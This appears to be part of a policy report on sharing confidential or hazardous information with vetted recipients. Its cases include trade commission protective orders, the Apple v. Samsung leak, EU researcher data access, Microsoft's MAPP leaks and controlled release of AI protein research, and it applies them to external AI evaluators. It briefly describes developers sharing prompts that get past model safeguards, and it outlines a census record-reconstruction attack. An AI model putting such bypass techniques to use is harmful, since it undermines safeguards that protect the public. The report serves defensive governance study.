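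The U.S. International Trade Commission revised its application form in July 2024. Applicants must now name any related dispute in which they represent someone and keep this information up to date while they have access. If they put confidential data on a shared server, they must ensure that only authorised people can open it. The older form, described in the Commission's *Summary of Commission Practice Relating to Administrative Protective Orders* (2023), had neither condition. An AI evaluator could similarly tell a developer about its other clients, which would be far less of a burden than turning those clients down.

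The Commission can punish a breach by banning the recipient, along with the recipient's partners, colleagues and employer, from practising before it for up to seven years. It can also refer the case to federal prosecutors or a professional ethics panel, strike the party's submissions from the record, deny further access, or issue a public or private reprimand. A warning letter doesn't count as a sanction, but the Commission takes it into account if it investigates the same person again.

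The sanctions that the Commission actually imposed in fiscal year 2024 were much milder. It reported four cases.

| What the recipients exposed | Who noticed | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Confidential data in a public court brief, and again as recoverable text in the corrected version | The other law firm working on the brief | One private reprimand, one warning letter |
| Two tables in a public brief | A different law firm, about two hours later | Two private reprimands, one warning letter |
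| An opponent's information in a public filing, which the firm also sent to its clients | The opponent's lawyers, the next day | Two private reprimands |
| Pricing data on a slide shown at two meetings and a public hearing | A Commission employee at the hearing | One private reprimand |

The Commission found that all of these breaches were accidental, and it banned nobody. Reporting a breach promptly counts in a recipient's favour, but the Commission still sanctioned the two lawyers in the third case, even though their firm had reported itself and changed its procedures.

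In each case, somebody noticed confidential information in a place where outsiders could see it. The consultant in the fourth case had already shown the slide to unauthorised people at two meetings, but this was discovered only when it appeared on a large screen at a public hearing. None of the cases involved a lawyer who quietly used a competitor's figures to advise a client. As with NIH's list of violations, the absence of such cases could reflect either good conduct or weak detection, and the summary doesn't give how many people had access that year.

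The Commission usually keeps the names of people it investigates confidential unless it issues a public sanction. A private reprimand therefore does little to warn a recipient's next client, so the recipient has less to lose. Confidentiality may encourage people to report their own mistakes, but Congress recognised in 1988 that companies will not trust the system with their data unless they believe that sanctions are effective.

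### Court orders and inspection rooms

Before a US trial, each side must give the other relevant documents, and a court can limit their use with a protective order. Many orders set several tiers of access. The parties may usually read documents marked "confidential", but only their outside lawyers and approved experts may read those marked "attorneys' eyes only". Source code often has even stricter rules.

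The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Proposed Modified Stipulated Protective Order* (2025) would limit access to source code in a lawsuit by George R.R. Martin and other authors against OpenAI and Microsoft over the use of their books. A party's source code would be available only on a computer with no network connection. Outside lawyers and up to three outside experts could read it after giving five business days' notice and the names of those attending. They would have to leave their phones outside, and could type notes but not copy any code. They could print limited extracts, and would have to keep a log of the files they printed and of everyone who had inspected the code.

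The code's owner could watch the reviewers, but only from outside the room and only to make sure nobody was recording, copying or sending out the code. A similar rule might help settle whether developers should watch embedded evaluators. It would let a developer check for copying without necessarily learning which tests the evaluators were running.

The proposed order also does not cover information that a recipient already knew or later obtained lawfully from someone else. This would help a company warned about a flaw its own staff had already found, if it could prove this. Either side may challenge a confidentiality label at any time. The parties must discuss the challenge within seven days, and the judge decides if they can't agree.

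AI developers have accepted similar inspections of their training data. Futurism reported that OpenAI agreed to let lawyers for Sarah Silverman and other authors view its data in a secure room at its San Francisco headquarters, the first time it had allowed an outside party to do so. Anthropic agreed to similar terms in the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order re Inspection Data Protocol* (2025), including a secured computer, no internet access and a directory describing the files. Debevoise's *AI Discovery Battles Heat Up* (2025) describes a court ordering an AI developer to produce its data and telling the parties to file an updated security protocol under seal. Users' conversations need different protection, and the protocol in *Daily News LP v. Microsoft* required OpenAI to make its best efforts to anonymise samples of ten million rows of conversation data before anyone used them.

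These cases show that a developer can let hostile outsiders inspect its training data without publishing the data. But authors don't build competing models, so they have less use for what they learn than a rival would. The greater danger is that the technical experts they hire will later work for another developer.

Courts sometimes restrict what experts can work on after seeing confidential information, because experts remember what they read. In patent cases, a "prosecution bar" prevents lawyers who have seen an opponent's technical secrets from helping their client obtain patents in the same field. The bar often lasts until two years after the case ends. Without it, a lawyer could word the client's next patent to cover the opponent's unreleased product. In *In re Deutsche Bank* (2010), the federal appeals court for patent cases accepted that even well-meaning people find it hard to set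 aside what they have learned. But it required anyone seeking a bar to show that the information covered, the work forbidden, the field and the duration all reasonably reflect the risk.

A lawyer under a prosecution bar can still represent the client in court. A comparable rule for an AI evaluator that has read a developer's training records would forbid it to advise the developer's rivals on training data for two years, but let it test their models. This would restrict the evaluator much less than a ban on all work for rivals.

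### Apple v. Samsung

The best-documented breach of a protective order began with a small mistake in Apple's patent and design infringement suit against Samsung. Samsung's law firm, Quinn Emanuel, hired the economist David Teece to analyse damages. His report described confidential patent licences between Apple and other companies, including Nokia and Ericsson. The firm's lawyers were allowed to read the licence terms, but Samsung's staff were not.

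According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Sanctions* (2014), a junior lawyer at Quinn Emanuel, working late one night in March 2012, failed to remove all the licence terms from a copy of the report meant for Samsung. The firm put this copy on a file-sharing site and emailed more than 90 Samsung employees instructions for opening it. The site came down within ten days, but Samsung staff had already downloaded the report and shared it. More than 200 unauthorised people eventually received it.

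That December, the same junior lawyer noticed the mistake and told a senior colleague and a partner. The senior colleague asked a Samsung lawyer, who had just received another copy, to delete it. Nobody looked for the earlier copies or told Apple or Nokia. In January the firm sent Samsung a corrected version, which still contained some of Ericsson's secret terms. The firm included an email chain that showed where to find the secret terms in the old version. In May 2013, the Samsung lawyer emailed the uncorrected report back to Quinn Emanuel, which again did nothing.

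The breach came to light through a licence negotiation between Samsung and Nokia on 4 June 2013. According to Nokia's Paul Melin, Samsung executive Seungho Ahn recited the terms of Nokia's deal with Apple, said he had learned them from his lawyers and added that "all information leaks". Ahn later said he had estimated the figure from public sources and had only pretended to be certain.

Nokia went to court on 1 July. Quinn Emanuel confirmed the disclosure to Nokia on 16 July, but Apple's lawyers heard nothing from Samsung's side until 1 August. Magistrate Judge Paul Grewal ordered Samsung to produce documents and witnesses. Because Samsung claimed legal privilege over many of the documents, he also reviewed more than 20,000 pages in private.

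In January 2014, Grewal ruled that even an accidental disclosure violated the order. He sanctioned Quinn Emanuel for having no second check on a document going to a competitor and for twice failing to report the disclosure, but not for the original mistake, since such mistakes are inevitable in a large case. He held Samsung equally to blame for the spread because it chose to circulate litigation documents widely among its staff.

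This is close to the negligence rule in Shavell's analysis, under which a party pays for an accident only if it neglected precautions. A developer could apply the rule to an evaluator by requiring that a second person check each public report and that the evaluator phone the developer on the day anyone discovers a leak.

Grewal couldn't establish whether Samsung had used the licence terms in its negotiations. Samsung suggested several other sources for Ahn's figure, including press reports and another law firm's study of public filings. Grewal found each explanation weak, but together they left him unconvinced that Samsung had used the report. He had unusually good evidence, including emails, more than 50 hours of testimony and Nokia's account of the meeting. An AI developer that suspects a rival of using its training methods would normally have much less evidence.

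The sanctions Apple and Nokia asked for included a ten-year ban on Quinn Emanuel representing anyone opposed to Nokia, and a two-year ban on the firm and Samsung taking part in any situation where they might use licensing information. Grewal called most of the proposals "ludicrously overbroad". He ordered Quinn Emanuel to repay the costs of the sanctions dispute and ensure that Samsung kept no copies of the confidential version. For the rest of the two related cases, Samsung's lawyers also had to let Apple's lawyers check redacted documents before distributing them.

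In June 2014, Grewal set the payment at $1,145,027.95 for Nokia and $893,825.77 for Apple, about $2.04 million in total. These figures appear in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Samsung's Motion for Relief from Nondispositive Order of Magistrate Judge* (2015). That order dealt with a dispute over 92 of the privileged documents, which was still going on a year later.

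The payment covered what Apple and Nokia had spent proving the breach, with no added penalty. Grewal thought the payment and the public finding of wrongdoing would discourage similar conduct. They probably would discourage carelessness, since a second check on redactions costs far less than $2 million. But a company that expected to gain tens of millions from a competitor's licence terms might risk such a payment. Fortune (2014) quoted Grewal's earlier explanation that confidential information stays confidential because lawyers and their clients follow court orders.

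### Researcher access under the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act imposes extra duties on online platforms and search engines with more than 45 million users in the EU. Article 40 lets researchers who study risks to society, such as the spread of illegal content, request these companies' data. Vetted researchers have been able to apply for unpublished data since October 2025. The scheme may already cover ChatGPT. Reporting on a conference talk in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act*, Bruns (2026) noted that the EU had recently designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine.

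Suppose a university team wants TikTok's internal records to study how its recommendations affect teenagers. Because TikTok's European base is in Ireland, the team applies to the Irish regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, either directly or through the regulator in its own country. The team must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose its funding and explain how it will keep the data secure and confidential. According to Coimisiún na Meán's *DSA Article 40 Data Access Frequently Asked Questions* (2025), it must also use the data only for the stated research and show that the access is necessary and proportionate.

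The Act requires vetted researchers to commit to publishing their results free of charge within a reasonable time. This helps prevent suppression of the results, which few confidentiality agreements do.

If the Irish regulator approves the application, it sends TikTok a "reasoned request" for the data. TikTok has 15 days to ask for changes, and may do so only if it lacks the data or if access would seriously endanger its security or its confidential information, especially trade secrets. It must then propose another way to meet the researchers' needs. The regulator decides, and TikTok can seek mediation if it still disagrees. Platforms may also suggest conditions of access, such as a secure environment, but these suggestions don't bind the regulator, as the European Commission made clear in the 2025 delegated act that fills in the details of Article 40.

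The regulator can terminate researchers' access to the data if it finds that they no longer meet the conditions, according to a Mondaq guide to the Irish procedure. A platform that suspects a breach can complain to the regulator but can't end the access itself. Researchers who mishandle personal data may also face a fine under data protection law, but fines under the Digital Services Act apply only to companies.

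The procedure has been slow. Regulators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026 and were still assessing them, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). The Commission held the roundtable almost seven months after applications opened, partly to prepare for the first requests to platforms.

Some experienced applicants have also failed. DSA Observatory's *If at first you don't succeed* (2026) describes a team that applied on the first day, 28 October 2025. Two of its members had taken part in a pilot on how to carry out Article 40. The Irish regulator replied on 19 February 2026 that the application had failed five of seven criteria, including independence from commercial interests and proof that the team could protect the data. An independent safety researcher without a university's legal and security staff would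 probably find these criteria even harder to meet.

The EU has enforced Article 40 only against companies that refuse access. In December 2025, the Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data. *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40* (Marsh and Seiling, 2026) explains that platforms assess requests for public data themselves, under a separate part of the Article. X accepted only 4.7 per cent of these requests, according to the Commission's decision as described in *How Researchers Won a Legal Fight to Access X's Data* (Alvarado Rincón, Ruf and Bering, 2026). In February 2026, a Berlin court also ordered X to give one organisation access to public data for research ahead of Hungary's elections.

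The Commission accepted X's revised remedies in July 2026. X promised free access through its software interface and a faster application process. Samuel (2026), in *X's Data Access Remedies Are a Win for Researchers*, warns that the public knows few details of the new process, so researchers can test it only by applying. X's record is a good reason to have a regulator decide who gets access, although the regulators' slow start shows that this also causes delays. X's record provides no evidence on whether vetted researchers will keep their promises about unpublished data.

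### Recipients with no licence to lose

The three regimes differ most in what a recipient has at stake.

| | Trade Commission | US courts | Digital Services Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| How breaches come to light | Other lawyers or officials spot exposed data, or the recipient reports itself | The recipient reports itself or the owner complains; the court can then compel evidence | Supervision by the regulator, or complaints |
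| Who decides | The Commission, or a judge within it | A judge | The regulator in the platform's home country |
| What a recipient could lose | Up to seven years' practice before the Commission, and possibly a professional licence | Money, the case itself or, after referral, a professional licence | Access to the data, and possibly a data protection fine |
| Heaviest outcome in the cases described | Private reprimand | About $2.04 million in costs and a public finding | None reported |

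An AI evaluator's promise is less convincing than a lawyer's because no licensing body can end the evaluator's career. If the evaluator misuses one developer's secrets, that developer can refuse to work with it again, but other developers may never hear about the breach.

Economists don't need a licence, so the Trade Commission already has to deal with this problem. It admits economists who work under a lawyer, whom it can also hold responsible, and economists who appear before it regularly and so have future business to lose. It can still sanction the economist personally, as it did over the pricing slide. An AI evaluator could work under a law or accounting firm that answers for the evaluator's conduct. Or several developers could agree to exclude any evaluator that a neutral body finds has broken its promise.

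In the running example, the evaluator could gain $2 million from misuse and the chance of punishment is one in five, so it needs to have $10 million at stake to deter misuse. If all its work for developers leaves a surplus of $0.5 million a year, a seven-year exclusion would cost it at most $3.5 million. A bond or some other penalty would have to cover the remaining $6.5 million. Otherwise, the chance of punishment would have to rise to about 57 per cent.

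Exclusion is more useful against a dishonest employee, who wouldn't pay their organisation's bond but would suffer from seven years without work in the field. To make this threat credible, each employee should sign the agreement personally. The Trade Commission has repeatedly found that people who used confidential data without signing its order could not have breached it. It could act against them only under a separate rule, which applied because they appeared before it regularly. A similar rule wouldn't reach the many AI researchers who would be working with such an agreement for the first time.

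A shared exclusion list could also make evaluators afraid to criticise any developer that uses it. The bans that Apple and Nokia proposed show how much a company may demand when it believes someone has misused its secrets. In all three regimes, someone other than the information's owner decides whether a recipient broke the rules and what the penalty should be. Developers would need to accept the same limit.

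## Cases of sharing dangerous technical knowledge with vetted recipients

Leaks of dangerous technical knowledge mainly harm people who never signed an agreement about it. If instructions for breaking into a common piece of software leak, the main victims are the hospitals and offices that run it. A leak of knowledge that could help someone make a toxin would also mainly harm outsiders. By contrast, the leak of Apple's licence terms did the most harm to the companies that had negotiated them. Microsoft has the longest public record of sharing dangerous technical knowledge on conditions.

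### Microsoft's early warnings to security firms

Microsoft releases fixes for flaws in its software on a fixed Tuesday each month. Each fix also helps attackers, because they can compare the old and new versions, work out what the flaw was and attack customers who haven't installed the update yet. Security firms had to do the same analysis before they could block such attacks, according to Van Horenbeeck (2012), whose team ran the program that Microsoft started in 2008 to address this problem. The Microsoft Active Protections Program (MAPP) tells selected security firms about flaws shortly before the fix comes out.

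Members receive a technical description of each flaw and instructions for recognising an attack. They may also get proof-of-concept code, which triggers the flaw harmlessly so that a firm can test its defences. All of this would help someone write a real attack.

To join, a firm must sign a nondisclosure agreement and sell products that protect Microsoft's customers. It must also build its own defences from the information, show that it can keep data safe, and stay out of the business of making or selling attack tools. If it has a duty to report vulnerabilities to anyone else, it must tell Microsoft. Members report 10 days after each monthly release, and after 30 days they list the flaws they have built protections for. These reports can reveal that a member isn't using the information for its permitted purpose, but not whether a member is also using it for a forbidden one.

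Microsoft now divides members into four tiers.

| Tier | Notice before the monthly release | Members |
|---|---|---|
| Entry | 6 hours | Firms that must report vulnerabilities under a law or policy |
| Entry+ | 24 hours | Firms with no such duty |
| Advance Notification Service | 5 days | Experienced firms that share threat data and have no such duty |
| Validate | No period given | Invited firms that test Microsoft's guidance and have no such duty |

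(Microsoft's page is inconsistent about whether new members without a reporting duty start at Entry or Entry+.)

A short notice period is itself a safeguard. Van Horenbeeck wrote that Microsoft gave members enough time to prepare while limiting the harm if the information got out. A short period limits harm even if Microsoft never learns who leaked the information, but it also gives defenders less time to prepare. O'Brien and colleagues' proposal for reporting dangerous AI capabilities would instead give defenders as long as possible before publication, which would also give a dishonest defender longer to misuse the information.

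### The leak of 2012

In March 2012, Microsoft released a fix for a serious flaw in the Windows feature for controlling a computer remotely. Proof-of-concept code appeared online within hours, according to SecurityWeek's *Microsoft Drops Chinese Vendor From MAPP After NDA Violations*. Writing for Microsoft, Wee (2012) confirmed in *Proof-of-Concept Code available for MS12-020* that the code appeared to match what MAPP members had received. The code could crash a computer, but Microsoft knew of no public code that could take one over.

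Luigi Auriemma, the researcher who discovered the flaw, recognised his own work in the leaked code. He had given it to the Zero Day Initiative, which buys details of flaws and passes them to software makers. The Initiative denied leaking it. The code also contained markers that Microsoft's security staff used. These clues made it very likely that the code had passed through Microsoft. But if every member's copy had the same markers, nobody could tell from them which member was responsible.

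In May, Wee (2012) announced in *MAPP Update* that Hangzhou DPTech Technologies, a Chinese security firm, had breached its nondisclosure agreement and that Microsoft had removed it from the program. Dark Reading's *Microsoft Fingers Chinese Firewall/IPS Vendor In Windows Exploit Leak* reported that Microsoft wouldn't say how it had identified DPTech or exactly what the firm had done. SecurityWeek couldn't reach DPTech, and the firm's motive remained unknown.

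The expulsion was therefore based on Microsoft's own finding, which outsiders couldn't check. Microsoft shared the information, investigated the breach and decided the outcome, whereas in the trade and court systems someone other than the information's owner decides. The finding is still much stronger than anything Microsoft has published about later incidents, because Microsoft named the firm and said it had broken its agreement.

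Microsoft said it had strengthened its controls starting in May, but didn't specify how. Dark Reading's *Microsoft Extends MAPP To Incident Responders* (2013) reported that Microsoft would still lengthen members' notice period from 24 hours to three business days. Microsoft seems to have decided that giving defenders more time to prepare was worth the extra risk.

### Suspicions in 2021 and 2025

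Microsoft removed two more Chinese companies, Huawei in 2019 and Qihoo 360 in 2020, after the US government placed them under export controls, so these removals are not evidence of a leak.

In 2021, hackers compromised tens of thousands of organisations through flaws in Exchange, Microsoft's email server software. The Wire China's *Microsoft's Hacking Headache* (2025), citing Bloomberg, says Microsoft scrutinised two unnamed Chinese members of the program on suspicion of leaking. The suspicion never led to a public finding. Windows Central's *Attack on Microsoft Exchange servers may have been caused by a leak* reported that Microsoft might change which members were in the program's highest tier.

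The next suspicion concerned SharePoint, a document management program. In May 2025, a researcher demonstrated a flaw in it at a hacking competition in Berlin, and Microsoft planned to release a fix on 8 July. Microsoft's *Disrupting active exploitation of on-premises SharePoint vulnerabilities* (2025) dates the first attempted attacks to 7 July or earlier. It names two Chinese state groups and a third group that Microsoft believed, with moderate confidence, was based in China.

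Outlook Business' *Microsoft Probes Whether Chinese Hackers Used Security Alert to Exploit SharePoint Flaw* quotes Dustin Childs of the Zero Day Initiative, who said members had received notices on 24 June, 3 July and 7 July. He thought the most likely explanation was that someone in the program had used the information to build the attacks. The dates were 14 days, five days and one day before the planned release, which fits the notice periods that The Wire China and an older Microsoft description give for the program's different tiers. If each notice went to one tier, most members had at most a few hours before the attacks began, so a leak would more likely have come from the smaller groups that were notified earlier.

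The timing and the number of groups that attacked at once are good reason for suspicion. But members weren't the only people who knew about the flaw. Childs's own organisation had the details because it ran the Berlin competition, though nothing suggests that it leaked them. Hackers may also have found the flaw independently. The third group's ransomware attacks began only on 18 July, when anyone could already have studied the published fix.

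Bloomberg's *Microsoft Probing Whether Cyber Alert Tipped Off Chinese Hackers* (2025) reported, citing unnamed sources, that Microsoft was investigating a possible leak from the program. In August, Bloomberg's *Microsoft Curbs Early Warnings to China Firms About Flaws* (2025) reported that the company had restricted access in July for members in countries, including China, that require firms to report vulnerabilities to their governments. Microsoft didn't publicly accuse any member of leaking. SC Magazine UK's *Microsoft Restricts Chinese Firms' Early Vulnerability Warning System Access* noted that details of the investigation hadn't been released.

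Microsoft gave the reporting laws as its reason for the restriction, and a company can restrict a recipient because the risk is too high, without having found a breach. FDD's *Microsoft Severs Chinese Access to Cybersecurity Vulnerability Information* (2025) therefore goes too far in arguing that the restriction "appears to confirm" that Beijing passes MAPP information to hackers. FDD is a Washington research institute that wants other US companies to cut off Chinese firms too.

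Those laws are a serious problem whether or not anyone leaked in 2025. The Wire China describes a 2021 Chinese regulation that requires firms to report software flaws to a ministry within 48 hours of discovery. The publication also found that 12 of the program's 19 Chinese members were official contributors to a vulnerability database run by China's foreign intelligence service. Ten of the 12 were in the top class, which must submit at least 20 flaws a year. Members therefore had the opportunity to pass on Microsoft's information and were under pressure to report flaws, but this doesn't show that any of them passed on a particular warning.

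A firm can't keep a promise of secrecy to Microsoft if its government can lawfully demand the secret. A larger penalty might make the firm leave the program, but it wouldn't remove the conflict. Giving the firm only six hours' notice of a flaw before the patch comes out works better, because the firm can wait until after the release and still meet a 48-hour reporting deadline. With five days' notice, it would have to report the flaw before the patch came out. The firm could still report at once under the six-hour rule, but hackers would then have only a few hours' head start. They would also have less to work with, because Microsoft no longer gives proof-of-concept code to firms subject to these reporting laws.

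This restriction reduces the damage from a leak but does little to deter one, because it applies equally to members that kept their promises and to any that didn't. A firm in China can't avoid it by behaving well. When it is nearly impossible to identify who leaked, the discloser can still protect itself by sharing less with the whole group, though this also disadvantages the honest members.

### Controlled release of research on AI-designed proteins

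Companies that make DNA to order use software to check whether an order matches a known hazard. *Strengthening Nucleic Acid Biosecurity Screening Against Generative Protein Design Tools* (Wittmann et al., 2025) found that this software often missed dangerous proteins that had been redesigned with AI. The Microsoft-led team worked confidentially with the software's makers to improve it before publishing in *Science*. The improved software caught about 97 per cent of the designs that seemed most likely to work.

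Other scientists needed the data and code to check the results and build better screening software, but they could also help someone evade screening. The researchers therefore gave the files to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a nonprofit based in Geneva, to release under conditions. Eric Horvitz, one of the researchers and Microsoft's chief scientific officer, described the arrangement in *When AI Meets Biology* (2025).

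Applicants tell IBBIS who they are, where they work and what they want to do, and biosecurity experts review the request. The material is tiered by hazard, from low-risk summaries up to the software itself. A student who wants to understand one of the paper's graphs might need only the lowest tier, while a company that sells screening software could make a case for the designs. Successful applicants sign an agreement that limits their use of the material and includes confidentiality terms. IBBIS can loosen the restrictions if the material becomes less dangerous, and another organisation can take over if IBBIS closes.

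Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to pay for this. Long-term funding is needed because the files could remain dangerous long after the authors have moved to other work, and someone has to review applications for as long as the restrictions last. With an endowment, IBBIS also doesn't need fees from the people it approves.

The arrangement is much better at screening recipients than at monitoring them afterwards. An approved researcher could use the code for another project or show it to a colleague, and IBBIS might never find out. The number of applications and refusals would give some indication of how strict the review is. The records of health data custodians suggest that IBBIS would have to audit some recipients to learn whether they keep their promises.

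### Graded access to hazardous biological data

IBBIS controls the files from one study. *Biological Data Governance in an Age of AI* (2026), also in *Science*, proposes grading biological data more generally by their potential for harm, because data that help AI models predict what a virus will do could also help someone design a more dangerous one. Its "Biosecurity Data Levels" resemble the safety levels that laboratories already use for dangerous microbes. Most data would stay open, and the controls on the rest would be stricter at higher levels. The most sensitive category would include new data that link changes in a dangerous virus's genes to properties such as how easily it spreads.

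Grading data could also protect safeguards that developers build into their models. The developers of Evo 2, an AI model trained on DNA, left out the genomes of viruses that infect humans, other animals or plants. This precaution achieves much less if anyone can download those genomes and train the model on them later.

Supporters of open science object that biology has advanced quickly because researchers share their data freely. AlphaFold, the AI system that predicts protein shapes, learned from a public collection that laboratories built over decades. During an outbreak, a virologist who must wait weeks for a committee's approval loses time that matters to patients. Researchers at small or poor institutions would probably suffer most, because they have nobody to prepare security plans and contracts. Even experienced applicants have failed to get platform data in Europe.

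Supporters of the proposal reply that the restrictions would cover only a narrow class of data, that qualified researchers could still apply for access to the data, and that publication, unlike a restriction, cannot be reversed. This is convincing for new data about the most dangerous viruses, but much less so for data that are already public, because copies exist worldwide and restrictions would mainly inconvenience people who obey them. The proposal also depends on someone recognising the hazard early enough, and scientists may not know that a result is dangerous until they have shared it with colleagues.

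O'Brien and colleagues use a hypothetical case to show why biological hazards need longer protection than software flaws. In it, a freely available design tool becomes much better at designing pathogens. Reporting this to governments could let them follow progress and gradually develop countermeasures. A software company can often repair a flaw within weeks, but developing a vaccine and giving it to millions of people takes far longer.

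### Warnings between rival AI developers

Every company that receives information through the Frontier Model Forum's arrangement also discloses information of its own. The six companies in the pilot are Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They share information about flaws in AI models, such as ways around their safeguards; threats from people trying to steal or manipulate models; and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm.

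Suppose Amazon finds that a certain style of prompt makes its model help with a cyberattack. Under the agreement, it could warn the other five, which could then try the prompt on their own models and fix them. They could also use the warning for safety research or to improve their monitoring, both listed as permitted uses, but not to make their own models better at cyberattacks for commercial customers.

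The Forum says it built a legal and technical structure to protect intellectual property and comply with competition law. Its public account mentions no penalty for misuse, no audits and no body to settle disputes. The agreement between the companies may include some of these, but an outsider cannot tell whether a company that broke the rules would face any consequence. A bond is one possible addition.

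Expelling a company would be harder for the Forum than for Microsoft. MAPP has around 100 members, so losing one has little effect on the rest. If the Forum expelled one of its six companies, the other five would stop receiving that company's warnings, and the expelled company's users would no longer benefit from the warnings of the other five. The expelled company might also complain that its competitors had combined to shut it out, which competition regulators examine closely.

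A company that distrusts a rival can share less, which is easier than starting an open dispute. Nobody else can see the warnings it withholds, so withholding them could do more damage than a dispute would, and it would hurt all the members, not only the one that caused the distrust.

The Forum wants to admit other AI developers and look into sharing with governments. More members would share more warnings, but each leak would also have more possible sources.

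### When exclusion is enough

The threat of exclusion deters a recipient that expects to need more information later. Suppose membership of MAPP is worth $500,000 a year to a security firm that expects to stay for six years. Expulsion would cost the firm $3 million, ignoring interest, so a one-in-five chance of expulsion would be enough to deter a leak worth up to $600,000 to it. A researcher who needs files from IBBIS for a single project would lose almost nothing from being excluded afterwards, though a public finding of misuse could still harm their career.

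Expelling members who leak also suits MAPP because the information it shares quickly loses most of its value. After DPTech was expelled, anyone who had copied the leaked code still had it, but customers could protect themselves by installing an existing patch. No similar fix exists for a leaked method of making a pathogen. When a hazard lasts, the discloser has to rely much more on precautions before sharing, such as removing details the recipient doesn't need or keeping the files in a secure environment.

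Exclusion has even less effect on a recipient that leaks for its government. Adam Kozy, a consultant on Chinese hacking, told The Wire China that he hadn't seen China fear American reprisals over such leaks. Other experts told the publication that there were limits to what Microsoft could do alone and that a lasting solution would probably need action from the U.S. government.

Removing every Chinese firm would also have slowed protection for many of Microsoft's own customers in China. Moving the firms to a lower tier kept some of that protection and reduced what could leak. Demotion could also be used to sanction an individual member. Recipients have more reason to believe a threat of shorter notice or less detail than a threat of removal, because it is easier for the discloser to carry out. England's health service, for example, never withdrew access despite finding hundreds of breaches.

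## Tests of technical safeguards against leaks

A developer that lets an evaluator check its training records can use technical safeguards as well as the threat of exclusion. To limit what the evaluator can take away, it could have the evaluator read the records on one of the developer's computers, in a room that its staff supervise. It could also put the records in a secure environment and inspect every result before it leaves, or keep the records hidden and answer only approved queries, such as how many documents mention a certain virus. To make leaks easier to trace, it could give each recipient a slightly different copy, so that it can tell whose copy a leaked passage came from.

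### Supervised rooms and devices

Supervising recipients' work makes it harder for them to copy files or keep them on an insecure computer. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a report for the British defence think tank RUSI, describes cases in which files left the developer's control. In February 2023, Meta sent its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and the full model then appeared on a public file-sharing network. In another case, a company working for Anthropic left open a folder that listed websites to use in training Anthropic's AI, although there is no evidence that anyone misused it.

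Charnock and colleagues list precautions such as review rooms on the developer's premises, escorts, background checks and accounts that switch off automatically. Other industries use these routinely, but neither paper measures how many leaks they prevent. At UK Biobank, a postgraduate reached the remote platform with a colleague's login, which would have been much harder in a review room where someone checked faces.

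The developer has to provide the room, the computer and the supervisor. Charnock and colleagues warn that companies may lack staff with the experience or time to run such safeguards. An evaluator may also have to work without its own software.

### The 2010 census tables

Researchers need to take some results out of a secure environment, so the Five Safes include output checks. The US Census Bureau found that tables that look harmless individually can reveal the underlying records when combined.

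After the 2010 census, the US Census Bureau released individual records only as a 10 per cent sample, and only for areas with at least 100,000 people. It considered tables safer because they contain totals, so it published them for single census blocks, some with one resident. Its main protection for the tables was to swap some households' records between places before calculating the totals.

Suppose a block has three residents. One table shows that they are a girl of 8, a woman of 40 and a man of 42. Another shows that two are white and one is Asian, and a third shows that both adults are white. No table gives anyone's age, sex and race together, but the three tables combined show that the girl is Asian.

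Abowd, Adams and colleagues (2023), in *A Simulated Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack on the 2010 U.S. Census*, did this by computer for the whole country. From 34 of the 180 published sets of tables, they rebuilt records of each person's block, sex, age, race and ethnicity. With ages grouped into 38 bands, an attacker could confirm from the tables alone that every rebuilt record in 70 per cent of blocks, home to 97 million people, matched the Bureau's confidential file. In those blocks, an attacker could also infer, with 95 per cent accuracy, the race and ethnicity of 3.4 million people who differed from the most common group on their block.

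Critics had criticized a much larger figure from the Bureau's earlier work. According to *Shots taken, shots returned regarding the Census motivation for using differential privacy* (2021), the Bureau estimated that an attacker who already had the names and addresses in the census's confidential file could identify about 180 million people, or 58 per cent of the population. Muralidhar (2022), in *A Re-examination of the Census Bureau Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack*, objected that a practically infinite number of reconstructions would fit the tables, each giving people different identities. *A Note on the Misinterpretation of the US Census Re-identification Attack* cites a simulation in which random reconstruction from national statistics worked roughly as well as the Bureau's method.

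The newer results answer both objections, but for fewer people, 3.4 million or about 1 per cent of the population. An attacker can tell which blocks have a reliable reconstruction, and anyone who guessed the most common group on the block would be wrong about all of these people.

For the 2020 census, the Bureau added random noise to its statistics using differential privacy, a method that mathematically limits how much one person's record can affect what is published. Abowd and colleagues compared this system with the available alternatives and found that only it both stopped the attack and kept the figures accurate enough for redrawing electoral districts.

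An output checker therefore has to consider a new result together with everything already released. Several evaluators might each publish a few figures on a model's training data, such as the share of text in each language or on dangerous topics. A rival could combine these figures to estimate the developer's data mix. The risk is smaller than in the census because an evaluator's report might contain only a few dozen statistics about billions of documents, while the census published more than 480 for each person counted.

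Noise would also make some safety claims harder to check. Changing a count by a few documents hardly affects a percentage, but it could hide whether a developer's filter missed three documents on growing a pathogen or none.

### Answers without the underlying data

With query-only access, the recipient never holds the records, but it can still infer private details by combining answers. For example, if a system gives the average salary of ten people and then the average of nine of them, the recipient can calculate the tenth person's salary. To prevent this, the operator has to refuse some combinations of queries or add noise to the answers. Similarly, Charnock and colleagues note that the probabilities a model assigns to possible next words can reveal details of its size and design, even if the model stays on the developer's servers.

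Evaluators limited to queries can also miss problems they didn't think to ask about. For example, an evaluator who only sees approved counts probably wouldn't notice an unexpected collection of laboratory manuals that they might have found by reading the training records.

A developer can ordinarily see the questions an evaluator asks its model, and could train its next model on them, deliberately or by accident. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argued that current methods protected evaluators' secrets particularly poorly.

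OpenMined, a nonprofit that makes software for analysing data without revealing it, has tried to protect both the developer's model and the evaluator's test questions with a secure enclave. This is a protected area of a computer whose chip encrypts everything in memory, so even the computer's owner can't read it. The chip also signs a digital fingerprint of the software it is running, which would change if anyone altered the software. Each side checks the fingerprint before uploading its secret. Both sides then approve the code, and the enclave runs the test and releases only the agreed results.

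The code can contain secrets too. Each side may hide parts of its own code if the enclave confirms that those parts use only approved operations, none of which can send data out.

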